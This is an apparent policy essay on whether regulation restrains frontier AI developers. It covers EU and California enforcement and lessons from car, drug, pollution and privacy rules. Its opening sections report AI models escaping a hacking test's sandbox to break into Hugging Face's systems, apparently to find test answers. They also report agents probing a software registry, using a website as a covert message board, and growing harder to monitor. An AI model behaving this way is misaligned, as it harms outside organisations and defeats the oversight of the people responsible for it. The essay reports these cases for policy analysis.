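The most serious accident so far happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. The models got out of the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. According to the state attorneys general who later wrote to OpenAI, the company did not know its models were responsible until Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI.

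Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that the accident apparently prompted Anthropic to review more than 140,000 of its test runs. Anthropic found three cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of outside organisations, because a configuration error had left a supposedly closed test connected to the internet. No rule required the review, and the most likely explanation is that Anthropic feared it had the same fault and that somebody else would find it first.

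SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this, because the law counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures somebody. The company disclosed the intrusion itself. The EU's rules were stricter, and OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about their accidents before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion but may not cover future accidents.

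The rule seems to have changed practice here, though OpenAI was about to make the news public anyway and might have told Brussels as a courtesy. Its handling of less famous incidents is better evidence. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI answered that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI also had not reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board.

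The Act requires companies to report "serious" incidents but doesn't make clear how serious they must be, and Euractiv suspects that OpenAI reads the word narrowly. OpenAI told the Commission about the accident that the law most clearly covered, but not about two others that it could argue weren't serious enough to report. This is consistent with a company reporting because it has to.

Companies may also fail to report incidents because they do not know about them, which is worse for anyone relying on reports. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in November that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). A company cannot report information it has never collected. If OpenAI failed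 to notice what happened at RubyGems, a heavier fine for late reports would help only by making it watch its agents more closely.

In the same week as the RubyGems dispute, OpenAI announced an internal system for reporting such behaviour faster and disclosed further cases. The law may have contributed, since the Commission had warned the industry about incident reporting earlier that month. But publicity is the better explanation, because the announcement came only a few days after the researchers' revelations.

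### What the EU has done with its powers

By 1 August 2025, the day before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began, 26 companies had signed the Code of Practice, including Amazon, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral (Euronews (2025)). Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but the other leading Western developers all signed the full code. The law itself best explains this, because a company that refused to sign would still have had to comply with the Act.

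For the next year the duties applied, but the European Commission could not fine anybody. The Commission describes its supervision during that year as a series of technical dialogues intended to improve how companies assess and reduce risks, and it still prefers dialogue to using its formal powers. It does not name any practice that a company changed as a result. The Act also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but many had supplied only sketchy information, or none, by the time the Commission gained its powers. Some of them may not have broken the law, since older models have until August 2027 to comply. Still, the duty evidently had little effect on some companies while the Commission could not fine them.

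The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq's date of 29 August cannot be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* and Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) both reported the requests on 26 August.

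The AI Office sent some of the requests to developers of the most advanced models, asking how they protect models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models once people are using them. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published a training-data summary or had ignored its informal questions.

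OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about their accidents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *AI must remain under human direction*. On 6 November, the Office asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Both companies had replied by 24 November (KultureGeek, *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*).

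The Commission is planning formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI, which could begin this month or in January, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officially, it has only asked for information and is assessing the replies. Four months after gaining its powers, it has not fined a developer, found a breach of the Act's duties for these models, or ordered a company to change or withdraw one.

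Its case against OpenAI and Anthropic would also face a legal obstacle. The AI Act largely exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Both companies' accidents happened during tests, so many lawyers think the Act does not cover them. But the exemption does not apply to tests in real-world conditions, and a Commission official has argued that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources mention another route, which is to treat the accidents as evidence that the companies had assessed their risks badly.

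If the lawyers are right, EU law would have much the same gap as California's, since the most dangerous moments so far have come before release. If the Commission wins, developers would have to follow the law inside their own laboratories, which could change their procedures more than any published framework has.

Even without a ruling, the requests have probably had some effect. Each company had to count its incidents and write down what had changed afterwards, knowing that the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. But the answers are confidential, and the Commission has little means of checking them. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, several civil-society groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build its own capacity to verify such claims, for instance about computing use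 and test results.

### OpenAI slows down

On 3 August, Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird and her counterparts in fourteen other states wrote to Sam Altman about the Hugging Face intrusion (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They told OpenAI to preserve its records and protect any whistleblowers, and asked it to stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could show that it could do so safely. None of the fifteen states has a frontier AI law like California's, so the attorneys general relied on general consumer protection and data privacy laws, which they said OpenAI "may have violated". They also warned of sanctions if it destroyed evidence. By November several states were investigating, according to Virkkunen.

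Later that month OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while smaller ones continued. It had already slowed work on another model, Astra, because of critical cyber risk. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that research and customer products carried on as before.

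The pause in training is the closest companies have come since 2025 to what people have in mind when they ask whether regulation can slow the race, but no regulation required it. SB 53 did not cover the accident. The attorneys general had asked OpenAI to stop certain tests, not to pause training, though their letter and the prospect of lawsuits must have given it more reason to be cautious. Fear of the technology probably mattered most. OpenAI had learned that its agents had been escaping its controls for months before the intrusion, and it was rewriting its safety rules as a result.

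It is hard to tell how much of the pause was due to fear and how much to concern about publicity, because the intrusion both frightened and embarrassed OpenAI. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider offered a more cynical reading, in which the company gets to boast that its unreleased models are frighteningly good at hacking and then takes credit for slowing them down. OpenAI may benefit in that way, but a developer that only wanted publicity would not need to keep its largest training run on hold.

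The pause was also short, and OpenAI took it alone. A Google DeepMind employee told Dixit that OpenAI's decision had not made government intervention less necessary. The employee was one of 1,134 people in the industry who had asked the US government in July for a way to slow the race. The employee thought that only the leaders are in a position to ease off, and that xAI would never do so voluntarily.

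### Has OpenAI changed its mind about regulation?

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, becoming the first large developer to do so. It had fought the state's first frontier AI bill in 2024 and had not supported SB 53 until Governor Newsom signed it. Since then it has backed the laws in New York and Illinois. It asked for the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor those models for conduct that gets past a third party's security and exposes its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and a built-in mechanism for pausing.

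This request is better evidence of OpenAI's aims than its general praise for regulation, because it is specific, would burden OpenAI as well as its rivals, and covers the kind of accident OpenAI had just had. Calvin, who had disputed the company's account of GPT-5.3-Codex, welcomed the request and noted that policymakers still find it strange that a model can be dangerous before its release.

There are still reasons for doubt. A law that copied OpenAI's description would cover an agent that breaks into a company and exposes its secrets, but might miss one that deceives its own developers or does damage without taking any data. The request also came in the last days of California's legislative session, when there was little time to pass a law. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, pointed out that some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn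 most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

AI companies can monitor their models during training without a law requiring it. When OpenAI asked for the amendments, it did not commit to this monitoring if they failed. It may have been unwilling to take on a burden that its rivals could avoid, which is also why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. The reporting system that OpenAI set up in September shows that it will do some of this work without a law, at least while it is under public scrutiny.

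## Has regulation changed other industries that had strong reasons to resist it?

California's frontier AI law is less than a year old, and the EU has been able to fine AI developers for only four months, so there is little evidence yet of how regulation affects the AI industry over time. Paper mills, carmakers, drug companies and websites have been subject to rules they didn't want for much longer, and researchers have measured what changed.

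### Studies of many companies

The broadest evidence comes from *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), which combines the results of 58 studies on deterring corporate crime, meaning illegal acts by a company or by employees acting for it. It compares four government approaches: passing laws, punishing offenders, regulating (for instance by inspection), and combining several of these. Laws alone and punishment alone had no significant effect on companies. Regulation had a significant effect in some kinds of study but not all, and only the combinations reduced offending consistently.

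Two years earlier, the same team published a longer review, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), which gives the size of the effects. Some of the studies compare two groups, such as inspected and uninspected companies, and express the difference in standard deviations. Others measure how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the table, a positive number means less crime.

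| What the government did | Group comparisons | Correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Passed a law | 0.02 (5 studies, borderline significance) | Too few studies |
| Punished offenders | 0.20 (5 studies, not significant) | 0.08 (10 studies, not significant) |
| Regulated | 0.87 (8 studies, significant) | −0.06 (18 studies, not significant) |
| Combined several measures | Too few studies | 0.11 (6 studies, significant) |

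A correlation of 0.11 is weak and accounts for only about 1% of the variation between companies. The figures for regulation contradict each other, possibly because inspectors visit the companies they suspect. A snapshot can then show more crime where there are more inspections, even if every inspection prevents some crime. Simpson and colleagues suggest instead that heavy regulation may provoke some companies to defy it, but they call this conjecture. The table covers studies that looked at companies at one point in time, and among the studies that followed companies over several years, none of the averages was significant.

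Better research also tended to find less deterrence. Where there was enough data to compare them, experiments found weaker effects than other designs, and newer studies mostly found weaker effects than older ones. Corporate crime is also a broad category that includes price-fixing, pollution, unsafe factories and missing paperwork. Four members of the team later argued that pooling studies of such a loosely defined subject is problematic (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, *Using Meta-analysis Under Conditions Of Definitional Ambiguity*, 2018). In a reply to the 2016 review, *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016), the criminologist Braithwaite noted that the advice to combine measures leaves open which ones to combine.

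Pollution studies are easier to interpret because they concern one kind of offence, which inspectors can measure. *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement* (Gray and Shimshack, 2011) reviewed the research, most of it American, and found that inspections and penalties substantially reduced later violations, both at the plant concerned and at other plants, and that emissions fell too.

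Shimshack and Ward's *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (2005) followed 217 large pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. The mills had to report every month how much of two water pollutants they discharged, and in an average month about 2% were over their limits. One additional fine in a state reduced violations across that state by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill, presumably because they saw that the regulator was willing to impose fines. Warnings and formal orders without a fine had no detectable effect.

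The mills reported their own pollution, so some may have responded to a fine by lying. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported more pollution when an inspector was present, and found no significant difference. But inspectors announced their visits, so a mill could have polluted less while they were there. Only eight of the 23 regulators in the study imposed any fines for these pollutants, so the estimate depends on a small part of the country.

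Fines are often the smaller part of what enforcement costs a company. In fiscal year 2011, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) collected $168 million in fines, but its enforcement actions made companies spend about $19 billion on pollution controls, according to The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement* (2012).

Few managers seem to calculate expected penalties as Becker's theory assumes. For *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (2005), Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan picked eight cases from 2000 in which polluters had received serious penalties, then telephoned the people responsible for environmental compliance at 233 businesses in the same industries. Only 42% recognised the case from their own industry. Of those who guessed the size of the fine, 68% guessed about a tenth of the actual amount. Yet 63% said that hearing about a penalty elsewhere had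 at some point made them act. Most had only reviewed their procedures, but about a third had installed new equipment. Those who rated the chance of detection and a fine higher were no more likely to have acted.

Thornton and colleagues conclude that most of these businesses were already complying for other reasons, and that news of a penalty reminded them to check their routines and reassured them that competitors who cheated would be caught. The survey relied on managers' reports of their own behaviour, and about 70% of the workplaces had fewer than 100 employees. In related interviews, reported in *Motivating Management* (2004), Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan found that managers responded much more to years of steady inspection than to any single case, and that small firms worried more about penalties than large ones did.

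Frontier developers have legal departments that would hear of every penalty, so they probably wouldn't share the managers' ignorance, but penalties might also reassure them. In the assurance game, Larkfield is cautious only if it expects Denholm to be cautious too, and a public penalty against Denholm for racing would give Larkfield some reason to expect that. But the paper mills had much less to lose by complying. A mill that keeps to its discharge limit pays for equipment and maintenance, but it does not risk losing the whole market to a mill that pollutes.

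### Cars: a rule the industry said it could not meet

American carmakers had little commercial reason to clean up their exhaust in 1970. The equipment would have made each car more expensive, while the cleaner air would have benefited everyone in the city, not just the buyer. A company that acted alone would have lost sales to cheaper rivals.

The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 required new cars to emit about 90% less carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel by the 1975 model year, and 90% less nitrogen oxide a year later. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, calls this a technology-forcing rule, meaning that it demanded a result the industry could not yet achieve. The Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*, a collection of industry warnings, quotes a manufacturers' association telling the Senate that carmakers "would be forced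 to shut down". Lee Iacocca of Ford said the bill "could prevent continued production of automobiles".

Carmakers could not easily ignore the regulation, because they needed an EPA certificate for each model before selling it. The penalty for selling without one was up to $10,000 per car, more than most new cars cost at the time, so no carmaker could have made a profit by paying the full penalty.

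Congress let the head of the EPA suspend the standards for a year if carmakers could not meet them, a provision that Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes as a "safety valve". Between 1972 and 1975 the agency assessed the available technology and held hearings on whether to suspend the standards. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, refused a suspension in 1972, but a court made him reconsider, and in 1973 he granted one with weaker interim limits. More delays followed, and in 1977 Congress put off the full cuts until the early 1980s and relaxed the target for nitrogen oxide.

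The interim limits were still strict enough to change how cars were built. Most American models for 1975 had a catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust pipe that turns the pollutants into less harmful gases. Lead ruins these devices, so the EPA also made rules in 1974 requiring unleaded petrol in cars that had them (*Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act*). Honda had shown that its new engine could meet the original 1975 limits without a converter, which weakened the argument that no carmaker could meet them.

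Cars on American roads are now 99% cleaner than in 1970, according to Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026), which gives much of the credit to the catalytic converter and to California's power to set stricter standards than the rest of the country. Later rules produced part of that improvement, but the 1970 law almost certainly brought the converter into ordinary cars, because few drivers would have paid extra for one and carmakers introduced it just as the limits took effect. The industry's objections won it several more years, after which it made most of the change it had called impossible.

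### Volkswagen: passing the test

Volkswagen cheated on the laboratory test that the EPA used to approve cars. In the 2000s the company wanted to sell Americans diesel cars that were clean, lively and cheap to run. But the equipment that would meet the US limit on nitrogen oxides used extra fuel, wore out sooner or needed a tank of fluid that drivers had to refill. Volkswagen's engineers instead wrote software that detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the pollution controls properly only then. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen sold about half a million of them in the United States, and about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

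Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They published their results in 2014, and Volkswagen misled regulators about the cause for more than a year. It confessed in September 2015, after the regulators threatened to withhold approval of its 2016 diesel models.

Volkswagen's emissions scandal has cost the company more than 30 billion euros, and two employees went to prison in the United States. That is more than Volkswagen could have saved on equipment, so the people responsible must have thought they were very unlikely to be caught, or not considered it at all. For years discovery was unlikely, because regulators ran a predictable test and seldom checked cars on the road. The law had changed how Volkswagen's cars performed in the laboratory, and the company acted as though the law required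 nothing more. European regulators have since added road tests.

### Drugs: waiting for approval

Before 1962, an American drug company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but could sell it if the agency raised no objection within a set time. After the sedative thalidomide caused severe malformations in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, Congress required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it. Companies had good reason to dislike this, because the proof was expensive and a drug earned nothing while they waited.

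*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) compared the number of new drugs before and after the change, and notes from Stanford University reproduce the counts. A "new chemical entity" is a drug made from a single compound that nobody had sold before. Most other new drugs are combinations of existing ones.

| Average per year | 1951–1954 | 1955–1958 | 1959–1962 | 1963–1966 | 1967–1970 |
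|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities | 39 | 42 | 44 | 17 | 15 |
| Other new drugs | 303 | 352 | 239 | 120 | 69 |

The number of new chemical entities fell by about 60%, from 42 a year over the whole earlier period to 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman accepted that the law had saved people from wasting money on drugs that didn't work, but he estimated that patients lost far more by not getting effective drugs. He estimated that the net effect was like a tax of 5% to 10% on their spending on medicines.

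Critics replied that the number of new drugs had peaked around 1959 and was already falling when the law took effect, a decline that the four-year averages hide. Introductions also fell, though less steeply, in Britain, which did not yet require proof that a drug worked. So the law probably caused only part of the decline. Counts of new drugs also leave out the disasters that an approval rule prevents. An essay from the Cato Institute describes the "exceedingly chilly reception" that such evaluations got from policy specialists, and notes that the right balance between risk and benefit depends on values that are hard to quantify. More recent work supports Peltzman's basic point that delay can forfeit large benefits. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

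The decline in new drugs, which Peltzman counted as a cost, shows that a law can slow an industry down. Even if the law caused only half of the decline, it held back a profitable industry for years when that industry wanted to move faster. It also held back good drugs along with useless ones, and a licence for AI models would probably hold back useful models too.

### Online tracking: a large fine and no approval

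Websites and apps earn money by letting other companies track their users, because advertisers pay more when they know who sees their ads. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, required them to have the user's consent or another legal justification for this tracking. Websites don't need a regulator's approval to launch, but the maximum fine is 4% of worldwide revenue or 20 million euros, whichever is higher. That is slightly more than the AI Act's maximum for general-purpose models.

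Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the sites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers when EU residents visited. An earlier version, *Privacy & market concentration* (2020), reported that sites facing larger penalties dropped more suppliers, as Becker's theory would predict. But sites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so the market became more concentrated. This study and others found that the number of suppliers later recovered.

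Over a longer period the effect was similar in size but took a different form. Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, followed 294 online publishers from May 2017 to December 2019 and compared those subject to the law with those outside it. Tracking increased in both groups, but less under the GDPR, which left each publisher it covered with about four fewer trackers (14.8%) than it would otherwise have had. The law mainly reduced trackers that collect and share personal data and had little effect on advertising trackers. One explanation is that publishers gave up the trackers they could most easily do without and kept those that funded the site.

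Researchers disagree much more about apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They conclude that GDPR caused about a third of available apps to disappear and cut the rate of new launches by 47%. Launches of apps that later became popular fell almost as much as the rest, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. They estimate that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the value they got from apps.

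Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed most of the missing apps itself. In December 2017 Google announced a minimum technical standard for apps, and it then carried out the first large removal in the store's ten-year history. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day in late March 2018, nearly two months before the law took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, lost about 10% of its apps in the quarters after the law, compared with about 8% in the quarters before.

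The Oxford researchers make a strong case about the apps that disappeared. Janßen and colleagues' survey of 650 German app developers supports it, since only one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the law, though developers who had already given up could not answer. The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to other causes. The Oxford researchers suggest that Google's stricter reviews and new search method contributed, but one in eleven of the surveyed developers said they had decided not to launch an app they had already built. The law probably discouraged some newcomers, though fewer than the headline figure suggests.

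Tracking inside apps changed less than the number of apps did. *Before and after GDPR* (Kollnig, Binns and colleagues, 2021) compared nearly two million Android apps from before and after the law and found only limited change in tracking by outside companies. Janßen and colleagues found that apps became less intrusive, but this partly continued an earlier trend.

These costs to small companies are a warning for AI regulators, because a rule meant to restrain the leading companies can also protect them from competition. SB 53 reduces this problem by exempting smaller developers from most of its duties.

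### How frontier AI compares

| | Can regulators measure the result? | Can they block sales? | How fast does the product change? | Are foreign rivals bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car exhaust | Yes, in grams per mile | Yes, before sale | New models every year | Yes, if they sell in the country |
| New drugs | Yes, through slow and costly trials | Yes, before sale | A drug stays the same for decades | Yes, if they sell in the country |
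| Online tracking | Partly, because outsiders can count trackers but can't see how companies use the data | Not before launch | Constantly | Yes, if they handle EU residents' data |
| Frontier AI | Poorly | Only the EU can, after release | A new model every few months | Only where they sell, and not in their research at home |

The biggest difference between AI and cars is measurement. Inspectors can measure a car's exhaust, but there is no agreed way to measure the chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it is much harder to show that a model lacks one, as OpenAI found when it had to argue that GPT-5.3-Codex could not work alone for long periods. Volkswagen deceived regulators who had a precise limit and a physical test. Deception would be easier for an AI company with a vague duty and its own choice of test. Regulators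 could avoid some of these problems by limiting things they can count, such as the computing power used to train a model, though these are less closely related to the danger than exhaust fumes are to smog.

Regulators could block sales in the two cases where the law changed an industry most. Carmakers and drug companies could earn nothing from a new product until regulators approved it, and Volkswagen admitted its fraud when it was about to lose approval for the next year's cars. The GDPR, backed by large fines, reduced tracking by about 15%. Three laws are too few to prove that approval made the difference, since they also differed in what they required and how easily regulators could check compliance. But the pattern fits the arithmetic of fines. No frontier AI law now in force requires approval before release, and such a rule would not have covered OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which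 happened during testing.

AI models change much faster than cars or drugs. The EPA spent three years on assessments and hearings about one set of car standards, and a drug company sells the same drug it spent years testing. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from recent models, so a six-month review of each new model would slow AI developers far more than it would slow carmakers, and the developers would fight it harder. Concessions would also matter more. Carmakers got their standards postponed a year at a time, but in Gan's model the dangerous part of the AI race lasts only 18 months, so a single one-year suspension would cover most of it.

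Foreign competition did little to undermine the car and drug rules. Honda and Volkswagen had to meet the American limits to sell in America, so American carmakers did not lose customers there to dirtier imports. AI laws can likewise apply to any company that wants American or European customers, and the GDPR has already reached websites and apps based outside Europe. But a Chinese developer can train a model at home, sell it there and publish it for anyone to download without permission from regulators in Brussels or Sacramento. AI developers and their governments care how capable a foreign rival's model is even if it isn't sold in their markets, whereas American carmakers had no reason to care how dirty cars were in countries where they sold none. A rule that covers only sales therefore leaves AI developers and governments with much of their reason to race.

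## Can developers escape or weaken the rules?

Volkswagen broke the law to keep selling its diesel cars, but a frontier developer that dislikes a rule has several legal ways around it. AI companies have already tried most of them.

### Staying just inside the line

Lawmakers can limit behaviour with a precise rule, such as "do not drive faster than 100 kilometres an hour", or a broad standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed". Drivers know exactly what the rule allows, and a camera can enforce it, but it lets someone drive at 99 in thick fog. The standard forbids that, but drivers may not find out what "reasonable" means until a court decides.

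AI laws use both rules and standards. SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is a rule, so Larkfield could avoid the law by keeping every model slightly below it. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, warns that companies will also split up or rename AI systems to avoid legal categories, but gives no data. The EU's duty to report "serious" incidents is a standard. It has no numerical threshold for Larkfield to stay below, but Larkfield can interpret "serious" narrowly and wait for somebody to object. OpenAI did something similar in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, when it called the wording of its own safety framework ambiguous.

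Precise rules may make this kind of manoeuvring easier. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates markets in which 80 companies compete for 240 rounds under a legal limit on risk. Each round, every company picks one of seven strategies, ranging from taking far more care than the law requires to openly breaking it. Companies learn which strategies pay, copy profitable rivals, and lose money through penalties and a bad reputation. The paper runs the simulation 30 times under each kind of law, including some precise enough for a computer to check.

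| Kind of law | Companies just inside the limit | Companies over the limit | Harm to consumers (model's scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, never changes | 36.7% | 22.3% | 0.175 |
| Precise, never changes | 41.1% | 27.1% | 0.202 |
| Precise, and the regulator adjusts it as problems appear | 40.9% | 22.4% | 0.194 |
| Precise and adjusted, with unpredictable audits and checks for harm | 38.0% | 21.1% | 0.177 |

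Under the precise law, more companies moved up to the limit, more went over it, and harm rose by about 15%. When the regulator adjusted the limit, companies mostly moved with it. The last design did better without more audits, by making audits less predictable and letting the regulator step in when a company seemed to be causing harm, even if it was within the limit. The checks for harm accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Harm went back up to 0.197 without them, but only to 0.179 without the unpredictable audits. The small effect of unpredictability is surprising, given how long Volkswagen cheated on a predictable test.

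The companies in He's simulation are invented, with costs and profits that He chose, so it can show only what might happen. The model assumes that a precise law has several effects at once, such as helping companies adjust faster and copy one another's tricks. When He made only the regulator's measurements more precise, 37.6% of companies ended up just inside the limit, barely more than under the vague law. But removing only the extra copying, or only the faster adjustment, from the full precise law lowered the share by about one percentage point. So the result depends on the assumed effects working together, and neither of those two explains much of it alone. The model also has no courts or lawyers, so companies can't exploit a vague law by arguing about what it means.

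The best design in He's analysis would be hard to apply to frontier AI, because a regulator can respond to harm only if some of it appears before the disaster. The break-in at Hugging Face was a warning of that kind, but a model that could help somebody build a biological weapon may do no harm until somebody uses it. The EU partly addresses this by combining a rule with a standard. The Commission can impose the stricter duties on a model below the 10²⁵ threshold, so developers can't reliably escape them by stopping just short of it.

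### Going to court

Elon Musk's xAI has challenged AI laws in three states. In California, it argued that a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data amounted to taking its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, criticising xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). PPC Land explains that xAI needed to show that the information it would have to disclose was secret and valuable. The dispute has since reached a federal appeals court, according to the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

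Minnesota banned AI tools that turn ordinary pictures of people into fake nudes, with a penalty of $500,000 per violation. Only one of the 198 legislators who voted opposed the ban. xAI sued on free-speech grounds five days before the law took effect, and a judge twice refused to suspend it. The judge took xAI's wait of nearly three months as a sign that the company did not really fear serious harm, according to the ruling quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). xAI has appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026).

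xAI had more success in Colorado. The state's 2024 law, the first broad AI law in the country, required companies to take reasonable care that AI systems did not discriminate in decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. xAI sued on 9 April 2026. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, arguing that the law violated the constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, whose job was to defend the law, then joined both of them in asking the court to suspend its deadlines, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports. The court agreed, and barred the state from punishing violations until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request to block the law.

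Colorado's legislature voted 57 to 6 and 34 to 1 to replace the law, according to LawFuel (2026), and the governor signed the new one on 14 May, 35 days after xAI sued. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Companies must instead disclose when they use automated systems in important decisions, and explain unfavourable decisions to the people affected.

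No judge had ruled on xAI's arguments by then. The lawsuit doesn't fully explain the new version of the law, because Colorado officials had wanted changes for a long time. In its complaint, xAI (2026) quoted Weiser calling the law "really problematic" the previous August, and Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes the new version as the result of several years of negotiation. But according to the complaint, nobody had yet introduced a bill to amend the law that session, so the lawsuit probably made the legislature act sooner.

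The new law should take effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that xAI's lawsuit could delay it too. The order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) also covers replacement legislation, and it gives xAI 28 days to ask for an injunction after the state finishes writing its detailed regulations.

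A lawsuit against a law seems to work best when the state that passed the law already doubts it. SB 53 would probably be harder to challenge in court than Colorado's law, because the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks and can't easily call them trade secrets. Opponents of the companies can also sue. On 12 November, four advocacy groups asked a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

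### Lobbying and elections

Between July and September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each company's highest quarterly total so far, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Together they reported $5.8 million. The $7.5 million in Infobae's headline is a watchdog group's count, which differs because Nvidia counts lobbying under a different legal definition. On the watchdog's count, spending rose 61% in a year. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million.

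These sums are tiny for the companies. Anthropic's lobbying spending for the quarter equalled about 15 minutes of its revenue. The filings list the subjects a company discussed but not what it asked for. OpenAI talked to officials about safety oversight and about antitrust protection for sharing information with competitors, and Anthropic's subjects included export controls.

In its written advice to the White House in 2025, Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Congress has so far declined to pass one. OpenAI warned the White House that state rules could "undermine" national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, collected the companies' submissions in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* and describes them as pleas for regulatory relief in exchange for voluntary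 cooperation. OpenAI has since backed several state laws, so a company's lobbying position can change within a year or so.

Two networks of political funds, both financed largely by people in the technology industry, spent money on opposing sides of the fight over AI in the 2026 congressional elections (NDTV Profit, *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, 2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
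|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Prominent backers | Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI; the investor Marc Andreessen | Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Its candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

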